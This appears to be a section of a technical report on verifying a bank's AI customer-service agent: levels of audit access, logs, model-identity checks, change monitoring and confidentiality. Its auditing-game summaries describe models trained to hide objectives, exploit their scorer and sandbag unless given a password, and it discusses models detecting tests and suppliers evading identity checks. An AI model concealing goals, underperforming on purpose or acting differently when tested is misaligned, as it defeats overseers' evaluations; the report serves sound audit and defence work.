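*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) for the point that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They add that sampling cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, so the result depends on the evaluator's technique. *AI Integrity* (2026),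 which is about secret loyalties in leading developers' models, says black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

### How far queries alone can go

Two experiments from November 2026 are more encouraging about black-box access, at least for small models. In both, GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model from OpenAI, audited clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from their details.

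For the first study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flaw might set the risk too low for a group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor or add a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age. The auditor, a large language model, examined each of the 32 models three times and could see only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Because the three runs on a model always agreed, Liu and Yang treated the 72 runs as 24 independent tests, which gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

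The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, though 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not found in the model. A verifier using an AI auditor on the bank's agent should therefore retest each reported fault before including it in its own report.

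The second experiment, in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), compared access levels directly. Liu and Yang trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients and gave the auditor a calculation tool that exposed either the weights or only the predictions. With the tool, the auditor recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and, in six out of six runs, found a group whose deaths had been under-recorded. It did as well from predictions alone as from the weights. When it had the weights in its prompt but no tool, it became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights.

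These results carry over poorly to a customer-service agent. The stroke models took 25 inputs, so an auditor could vary them systematically, whereas the agent accepts any text. The planted flaws were also large, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to report. The bank could apply the method more directly to a small component with a few numerical inputs, such as a model that scores refund requests for fraud.

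### Grey-box access

Access to a model's word probabilities can replace a lot of sampling. Suppose the model must label a refund request "allowed" or "refused", and it picks the wrong label once in 1,000 tries. A black-box verifier would have to repeat the request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. A grey-box verifier with access to the probabilities can see from one query that the wrong label has a 0.1% chance. Charnock and colleagues count being able to estimate a model's behaviour from fewer samples among the main benefits of grey-box access.

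The shortcut is much less useful for long answers, because a wrong explanation of mortgage penalties can be phrased in many ways and no single probability covers them all. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may also assign a very high probability to a wrong final word, because the error came earlier in the reasoning.

A verifier with access to activations can run other tests. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as the one that appears when the model makes something up. Tlaie and Farrell list such probes, along with membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. The bank would care about membership inference if it had fine-tuned a model on its customers' conversations.

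The verifier sees only the signals the supplier exposes and cannot search the rest of the model for the cause of a strange result. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, which is one reason a supplier might withhold them.

### White-box access

With gradients, a verifier can search systematically for inputs that break the model, where a black-box tester has to guess. It can alter activations and watch the behaviour change. It can also fine-tune a copy to see whether abilities appear that the model did not show before. These methods can reveal backdoors, hidden abilities and weak safeguards that ordinary questions miss. The verifier need not carry the weights away to use them. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator runs any process it likes on the model without being able to copy it. (Encrypted hardware is one way to arrange this.)

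Fine-tuning has an advantage against backdoors because the verifier may not need to know the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) showed that fine-tuning can bring out hidden behaviours without the trigger. However, the verifier has to supply examples of the behaviour it suspects, and nobody has yet established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

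The main evidence on whether deeper access helps verifiers find faults comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The training data, which is contextual information rather than white-box access, may have helped as much as the weights.

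*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tasks unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as piling up double negatives.

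A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to sort the models. The team could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations, but could not train anything. It classified one model in five correctly. It declared one of the two underperformers the only model fit to deploy, and was more than 90% sure that each benign model was cheating. The probes had correctly indicated deception in one underperformer, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the team did not trust them.

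The blue team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It got two of the five right, still fewer than coin tosses would get on average. Training on a single correct answer exposed the underperformer that the team had earlier cleared. Later analysis suggested that the same method would have caught the other one, but the team ran out of time before trying it on the relevant task. The training also raised some benign models' scores, so a jump in score did not prove that a model was an underperformer. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a trial game, which is too few to give reliable error rates.

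Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most configurations had one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many different openings and the model under test continued them as plain text.

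White-box tools did worse, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent often overlooked good evidence or followed misleading evidence. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to expose this. When a black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from that.

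The games are too limited to support a general conclusion against white-box access. The investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools. Some of the black-box tools also required control over the raw text that the model receives, which a supplier's ordinary chat interface may not allow. The games do show that more access can fail to help a verifier that lacks the time or skill to use it. However, they all involved models trained to hide something. The bank's problems are more likely to be an old tariff and a badly written instruction, which access to the model's weights would not reveal.

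### Records of the deployed system

Most of what the bank needs to know about its agent is in records that it keeps, or could keep.

| Record | Example of a fault it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | The search returned last year's tariff and the model quoted it accurately | Why the model chose one action over another |
| Tool logs | The agent told a customer it had refunded £20, but the tool paid £40 | Whether the bank owed the customer anything |
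| System instructions | Two instructions conflict, or none covers joint accounts | Whether the model follows them |
| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents) | It contains an outdated document, or one that customers should not see | Whether the search ever returns that document |
| Change history | Complaints began the day after somebody edited an instruction | Changes that the supplier made to its model without notice |

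*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much someone who reads only the final answers can miss. The study tested an agent that answers staff questions about business figures at a large online marketplace. In 30 runs on finance questions, the stronger of two model configurations gave a complete, plausible answer every time, but the traces showed that it had used the wrong source table in 15 runs and skipped a required step of the analysis in 27. In one case, its headline revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the correct ones despite using the wrong table. The company was testing its own agent and used few questions, but the setting is much closer to the bank's than the auditing games are.

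*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults found in logs, including customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A benchmark that records only pass or fail gives this error the same score as a harmless one.

Verifiers can also use logs to find faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of an airline customer-service benchmark had caused the score for succeeding in all five of five attempts to understate the agents' ability by nearly 50%. Log analysis in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) showed that one agent's built-in examples included questions from the test.

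A million conversations a month is too many for people to read, so software has to sort the traces first. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automated detectors could apply their rules correctly and still give an incomplete or misleading description of a trace. The verifier's staff should therefore read the flagged traces and some of the unflagged ones.

In a hypothetical case described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and each party can establish different facts about the fault. The firm can use its logs and documents to show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured. The model's maker can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A regulator who sees only the outputs can demonstrate the harm but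 cannot tell whether it came from the model or from what the firm fed it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise concludes that no single party has a complete view.

The full text sent to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost after the request unless the operator logs it. The retrieval index changes whenever somebody adds or removes a document. The bank should save a copy of the index and settings at the start of the test, or the verifier may be unable to explain a failure it has recorded.

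The supplier also holds contextual information, such as training details and internal test results. This can help a verifier decide where to look, but the verifier often has to take it on trust, and the supplier may share very little of it. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

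### Three levels, with time included

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels for outside tests of leading developers' models. They intend the levels to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
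| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, earlier versions, versions without safety training, filters on or off | System instructions, tools, outline of the training data, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, sampling methods, filter responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also tool configuration, settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
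| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The bank's verifier would not fit into any one row. It would probably get less model access through the bank's ordinary account with the supplier than at AL1, which includes model versions without safety training. The bank could give it all of the agent's software, which would count as AL3 information for a developer's model. The report on the bank should therefore state the model access, the information and the time separately.

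A verifier needs time to use its access. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blue team in the sandbagging game also ran short of time.

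The bank's verifier has a narrower job than looking for every dangerous ability in a new model, so it may need less than 20 days. It can calculate part of the minimum time from the failure rate it wants to rule out. At 1,000 conversations an hour, the 30,000 tests needed for a bound of 0.01% take 30 hours, not counting the time to score answers and investigate failures. A longer test also increases the risk that the agent will change before testing ends.

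More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. With word probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer samples, and good documentation saves days of guesswork. But Charnock and colleagues warn against treating the kinds of access as interchangeable, because a backdoor remains very hard to find through black-box queries even if the evaluator has the full training data.

### Matching access to the claim

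Deeper access creates risk and work for the party that grants it. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak could pass that knowledge to attackers. Someone also has to set up the access and supervise its use. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage these problems and can already provide AL2. Their argument is about developers who commission tests of their own models. A supplier with thousands of business customers has much less reason to do the same for each customer's verifier.

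Many claims about a deployment, such as the £50 rule on refunds, can be checked from outputs and logs alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading developers to have deep access, but they also want that access to be in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence the audit is meant to give.

In the table below, the least access is the minimum for a credible test. It does not guarantee that the claim will hold up.

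| Claim | Least access that can support it | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misquotes fees in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations | Black-box, plus the tariff and enough traffic data to choose representative questions | About 300 clean tests, and more if any fail |
| The agent resists a stated list of attacks | Black-box | Says nothing about attacks outside the list |
| A person approved every refund over £50 last month | Tool logs and approval records | The logs must be complete |
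| Wrong fees come from old documents and not from the model | Traces and the retrieval index | The traces must include the retrieved text |
| Last month's new instruction did not make answers worse | Black-box access to the old and new versions, plus the change history | Everything else must stay the same, including the model |
| A model fine-tuned on customer conversations does not reveal whose conversations it learned from | Grey-box, plus a list of records that were and were not in the training data | Covers only the inference methods tried |
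| The model is not hiding an ability that it failed to show in tests | White-box, or at least permission to fine-tune | Benign models can improve with training too |
| The model contains no backdoor | No level of access can establish this at present | White-box access improves the chance of finding one |

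## How to show that the tested system is the one in use

A verifier's report describes the agent the verifier tested, but the people who rely on the report care about the agent that is answering customers now. If the bank or the model supplier has changed anything since the test, by accident or on purpose, the report may describe a system that is no longer in use.

### How the two come apart

Sometimes the tested system already differs from the one in use on the day of the test. The verifier usually tests a staging copy, which may have fewer documents than production, a stricter filter or last month's instructions. The bank then edits its instructions and adds documents in the normal course of business, and the difference grows.

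The supplier can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (network addresses where a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

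Providers announce some model changes in public changelogs. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A customer could keep requesting the old model by its full name and get answers from the new one.

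Other changes are unintended faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Suppliers also have a financial reason to change a model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and computing time but slightly alters the answers. A dishonest company could also serve a cheaper model under the expensive one's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A bank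 that buys directly from the model's maker runs much less of this risk, but one that buys its agent from a software vendor should ask where the vendor buys its model.

Finally, the system may detect that it is being tested. The software that serves the model could identify an auditor's questions and send them to the better version. Or the model itself could detect signs of a test, such as invented customers with tidy problems, and behave more carefully than usual. A check of the model's identity won't reveal this second problem, because the tested model is the one in use.

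### Records of what is running

The easiest remedy is to write down exactly what the verifier tested. Version pinning means asking the supplier for a specific dated version of a model rather than a name that always points to the latest one. The bank should pin the version in both staging and production. But pinning is only a request, and the Together AI redirect shows that a hosting company can serve a different model instead.

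The bank can compute a hash for each part it controls: the instructions, each document in the search index, the tool permissions, the filter rules, the settings and the agent's code. It then hashes the list of hashes, and the verifier prints that final hash in the report. Anybody with access can repeat the calculation later. Changing even one comma gives a different result, and the list shows which item changed. If the bank wants to publish the hashes but keep the contents secret, it should add a long random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could discover a refund limit by hashing £10, £20, £30 and so on until one matched.

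A signed build does a similar job for software. The system that turns source code into an executable program signs a statement linking the hash of the code to the hash of the program. The production servers then refuse any program without a valid signature. If the verifier has read the code, the signature links that code to the program the servers accepted.

All of these records have the same weakness when the operator makes them. The bank could hash one folder and run the agent from another, and an administrator who holds the signing key can sign anything. The verifier can reduce the problem by computing the hashes itself, on the production servers, on a day of its own choosing. The bank can also send each day's hash to an outside party, so that nobody can rewrite the history later. That prevents backdating, though a record can still be false on the day it is made. (Attestation, in which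 the processor signs a statement of what it is running, is meant to deal with this.)

None of this covers the model if the supplier hosts it. The bank can hash its copy of an open-weight model and compare the result with the hash of the published file, but for a hosted model it has only a version name and the supplier's assurance.

### Comparing the answers

A verifier without access to the weights can still check whether the answers from the system in use resemble those of the tested model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the verifier has to compare many answers from each.

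Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The verifier sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a reference copy it trusts and to the endpoint it doubts. It then measures how alike any two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character. The distance between the two sources is:

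distance = average likeness within the reference set + average likeness within the endpoint's set − 2 × average likeness between the sets

Suppose answers are 50 fragments long. Two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

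To find out whether a distance of 6 is too large to be due to chance, the verifier can pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets and recompute the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.8%, and the verifier concludes that the sources differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantisation and hidden watermarks. The test caught nearly all swaps for an unrelated model and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged endpoints were as far from Meta's published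 weights as a different model would have been. The test cannot identify the cause of a flag, which could be quantisation, a software bug or another model.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest company might escape such tests, and their results are much less encouraging. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking models to identify themselves didn't help either. They could name their family and maker but not their size or whether they were quantised, and one line in the instructions could often make them claim to be a different model.

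The two-sample test also did worse in their experiments. On smaller models it usually caught quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised version. It worked better on larger models, but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. A test of this size would therefore be unlikely to catch a company that secretly sends a fifth of its traffic to a substitute model.

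Benchmarks are even less sensitive. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and a quantised version scored 77.8%. If the bank's own fee questions show no difference either, quantisation has probably not harmed the agent's answers about fees. But the verifier's other findings, such as how well the agent resists attacks, may not hold for the quantised version, and someone has to rerun those tests to find out.

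Cai and colleagues consider word probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, because even very small changes in the weights alter them. The verifier can use them only if the supplier returns them and the verifier has a reference copy of the model. The method in *DiFR* (2025) also needs a trusted copy. The supplier and the verifier use the same random seed when picking words, so the verifier can compare individual answers almost word for word.

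The bank's verifier has no reference copy of a closed model, but it can collect a few hundred of the model's answers during the test and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the model has changed since the test, which is what the relying party needs to know. The verifier can use the same method to compare the bank's staging agent with its production agent, by asking both the same fee questions.

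### Watching for changes all year

A test that costs a dollar becomes expensive if the verifier runs it every hour on many endpoints. Later methods are far cheaper, partly because they use very short answers.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

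The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. At its lowest randomness setting, a model picks the likeliest next fragment of text, so it normally starts its answer to a given input with the same fragment every time. For a few unusual inputs, two fragments are almost exactly tied, and the model may give either. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. The checker finds such inputs by trial and error, then retests them regularly.

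Suppose a model responds to an input with each of two fragments half the time. If the model is unchanged, three requests with that input will all return the same fragment with probability 2 × 0.5³, or 25%. With five such inputs, the chance that every input returns only one fragment across its three requests is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. So 15 very short requests can be strong evidence that something has changed.

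Over 23 days the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including the Together AI redirect. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, about 78% had at least one input the method could use. The method also fails if the endpoint hides the start of the model's reasoning.

These two methods detect a change without identifying the new model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, try to do both. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five questions and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished well among 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models in the cost analysis, it was correct more than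 99.5% of the time, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The reference fingerprint takes 5,000 requests but costs at most about a dollar, and later audits can reuse it.

The method can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute, and which substitute. So far the evidence for this comes from simulations using recorded fingerprints. The estimate assumes that the company diverts requests at random. But the method's questions are rather conspicuous, and a company that recognises them can send them all to the right model.

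A changed instruction or setting can also set off the alarm, even if the model is the same. This is a nuisance for a reseller's customer, but it can be useful to the bank because the report also covers instructions and settings. The verifier could keep two fingerprints, one from the supplier's interface and one from the complete agent. If only the agent's fingerprint changes, the cause is probably on the bank's side. The questions put to the agent would have to be about banking, because its filter may well block unrelated ones, such as a request to pick a colour.

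The more often a verifier runs a test, the more likely a false alarm becomes. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). At a 1% rate, the chance is 11%. The verifier should choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate low, and repeat any failed test before telling the bank that its supplier has changed the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

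All the tests described so far rely on inferring the model from its behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular answer came from particular weights, without revealing the weights.

First, before the verifier's test, the supplier must commit to the weights by publishing a short code. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the supplier cannot later match it to different ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is about proofs of training, treats the commitment as work the supplier does once, when it publishes the model, and reuses in later audits.

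Next, the supplier answers a request and proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and that running them on this input gives this output. In *NanoZK* (2026), the supplier hashes each layer's input and output and proves each layer separately, so many machines can work on the proof at once.

Last, the checker compares the commitment with the one published for the model and checks the proof of every layer. If any check fails, it rejects the answer.

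*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof of inference by itself shows only that some private weights produce the output, so something must tie those weights to the model that the verifier tested. The supplier could do this by proving a random sample of its answers during the test, then proving a sample of production answers against the same commitment. The input to each proof includes the bank's instructions and the retrieved documents, so if the verifier checks that input against the bank's hashes, the proof covers more than the model.

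The idea predates its use on language models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) proposed that a company commit to its training data and weights, prove that the weights were produced from that data, and then answer auditors' questions with further proofs. It demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

Cryptographic proofs of inference now work on language models, but they are slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. For a model with 13 billion parameters, making a proof takes up to 15 minutes. The benchmarks in *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) also stop at 13 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion. *Infrastructure for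 Verifiable AI* (November 2026) still describes making proofs as the bottleneck and points to specialised hardware as a way to speed it up.

If each of the bank's million monthly conversations needed only one 388-second proof, a month's proofs would take about 12 years of machine time. Real conversations would need more than one, and the bank's supplier probably runs a much larger model. A supplier could therefore prove only a small sample of the conversations.

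*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that is faster but keeps less of the model secret. The supplier commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The evidence includes the weights on that path, so the supplier reveals a small part of the model each time.

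### Checking selected parts of a computation

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids most of the computation that proofs require by rerunning only small parts of the work. The supplier first publishes a hash of the base model. For each request, it divides the model's layers into groups, records the numbers that pass from one group to the next, and sends their hashes to the customer. Later the customer picks a group. An enclave on the supplier's side reruns that group and compares the result with the record, so the weights never leave the supplier.

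The supplier makes these hashes itself, and the bank's own records had the same weakness. The hashes are more trustworthy here because the supplier has to send them before it knows which group the customer will pick. Each group's output is also the next group's input, so the records form a chain from the customer's own question and the published hash to the answer. A false entry breaks the chain somewhere, but the customer finds the break only by checking the right place.

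| | zkLLM | AFTUNE, smaller model | AFTUNE, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 7 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| Extra work when answering | 388 seconds for each proof | 4% to 14% longer | 7% to 15% longer |
| One check | 2.4 seconds | 6 to 13 seconds in an enclave | 18 to 27 seconds in an enclave |
| What a check covers | The whole computation | One group of layers | One group of layers |
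| What the checker must trust | The cryptography | The enclave, and an unpredictable choice | The enclave, and an unpredictable choice |

AFTUNE is good at catching a swap of the whole model, because every group would be wrong and checking any one of them would be enough. A change to one group is easier to hide. If the model has eight groups and the customer checks four at random, the chance of catching the change is 50%.

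The supplier also has to store between 0.8 and 3.8 megabytes for each request to the 8-billion-parameter model, or roughly 1 to 4 terabytes for a million requests. It has to run the model at 32-bit precision too, because Jin and colleagues found that the common 16-bit format causes so much rounding error that an attacker could hide changes in it. Weights take twice as much memory at 32 bits as at 16, so a supplier that quantises its models to save money would give up far more than the 4% to 15% in the table.

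Both methods need the supplier's help. A large model company is unlikely to set up either one for a single bank. A group of banks or a regulator might have more success. A bank that rents machines to run an open-weight model could ask the cloud company instead.

### How many answers to check

Suppose that 5% of the agent's requests go to a different version of the model. The verifier picks 60 requests at random and checks each one. The chance that all 60 went to the right version is:

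0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%

So the verifier has a better than 95% chance of catching the problem, provided that a check always detects the other version and nobody can recognise a request as a check. If a check detects the other version only half the time, the chance of missing the problem rises to about 22% (0.975^60). If the supplier recognises the checks and always sends them to the right version, the verifier will miss the problem however many checks it makes.

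A zero-knowledge proof comes close to meeting the first condition. At 388 seconds each, 60 proofs for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about six and a half hours. AFTUNE meets the condition for a swap of the whole model, and 60 checks on the 8-billion-parameter model would take under 13 minutes. The statistical tests do not meet it because a single answer provides almost no evidence, so a verifier can't run the two-sample test on 60 answers and cite the 4.6% figure.

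To meet the second condition, the verifier should choose which requests to check after the supplier has answered them and committed to its records. The verifier can then pick from real traffic, so the supplier has no test requests to recognise.

If only 1% of requests go to a different system, the verifier needs 299 checks for the same 95% confidence. The supplier could also divert requests only during busy hours, so spreading the checks over a month is better than running the same number in an afternoon. Some suppliers openly send requests to a fallback model when they are overloaded. In that case the verifier should test the fallback too.

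### The right system can still be unsafe

None of these methods shows that the identified system is safe. A model with a backdoor can be hashed like any other, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the backdoored weights produced the answer. If the agent quoted an old tariff during the test, proof that the same agent is still running also shows that the fault remains.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test also passes every identity check, as the two underperforming models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game would have done. The verifier can make the test harder to detect by copying the length, spelling and timing of real conversations. It can also score a sample of the bank's real traffic the same way as the test and compare the error rates. If the agent misquotes fees in 0.5% of test conversations and 3% of real ones, something differs between the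 test and real use, though not necessarily because the model detected the test.

### When to test again

The monitoring studies give a rough idea of how long a report on a hosted model stays current. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an endpoint has about an 81% chance of going three months unchanged and a 42% chance of going a year. The 2026 study found 8 changes at 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. On the same assumption, that gives a 55% chance of three months unchanged. Rates varied widely between companies. The 2025 study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and 9 at Fireworks' 14.

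An annual test is therefore too rare for many hosted models. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires quarterly tests, which are more defensible but can still leave a change undiscovered for weeks. It makes more sense to run inexpensive monitoring all the time, retest when something changes, and also test every quarter in case the monitoring misses a change. The 2025 study recommends its own monitoring method as a trigger for deeper investigation.

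Not every change should void the whole report. A finding lapses if the change affects a part of the system that the finding depended on. The verifier should write the rules into the report before anyone has a reason to argue about them. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the report | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or the supplier replaces the model | All findings about the agent's answers and actions lapse | Everything that involves the model |
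| The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions | Findings about actions and attacks lapse | The tool, its limits and the attacks |
| The bank edits the instructions or filter rules | Findings on the affected topics are on hold | A core set of questions, plus the edited topics |
| The bank updates the tariff | The report stands | Every changed fee, by script |
| The bank adds a new kind of document, such as complaint files | Findings about leaks and harmful answers are on hold | Access rights and attacks that use the new documents |
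| Monitoring detects a change that nobody announced | The report stands for a few days | The identity check, then the core set |

A core set of about 300 varied questions on ordinary topics is enough to bound the error rate at 1% if the agent gets them all right. Running the set takes under 20 minutes. Because the bank will see these questions repeatedly, the verifier should replace some of them each time.

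The verifier also needs to know when the system changes. The bank can report its own changes automatically by sending a new list of hashes whenever it alters the agent. The supplier has no duty to report changes unless its contract with the bank requires it. Without such a clause, the verifier has to rely on the changelog and its own monitoring. The report should state the dates of both the test and the last identity check, so that a relying party can see how old each is.

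## Keeping the operator's data and the verifier's tests confidential

Testing exposes confidential information on both sides. The verifier reads the bank's conversations when it investigates a failure, and the bank's staff can read the verifier's questions in the agent's logs. Ordinary protections such as redaction need no special hardware, but most make the test less informative.

### What the verifier can learn

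| What the verifier sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Customers' messages and the agent's answers | Names, debts, illnesses, divorces |
| Traces | Internal documents, names of internal systems, what each tool may do |
| System instructions | When the bank gives refunds, which products it promotes, what its filter blocks |
| Error examples | A customer's problem, and a way to make the agent fail |
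| Dashboards | Traffic, complaints by product, the date on which something went wrong |
| Word probabilities | Facts about the design of the supplier's model |

Error examples are the hardest of these to protect. The bank can delete the customer's name from a conversation in which the agent refunded too much, but the wording that produced the refund remains, and the verifier needs that wording to explain the fault. (A thief who broke into the verifier's systems would find such examples from all its clients in one place.)

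Word probabilities reveal less, but the information they do reveal belongs to the supplier. To choose each word, a model first computes a list of internal numbers, perhaps 2,048 of them. Its last layer turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 32,000 or more. Because all the scores come from 2,048 numbers, once someone has collected about 2,048 complete lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach this point gives the model's width, meaning how many internal numbers it computes, which often correlates with its total size.

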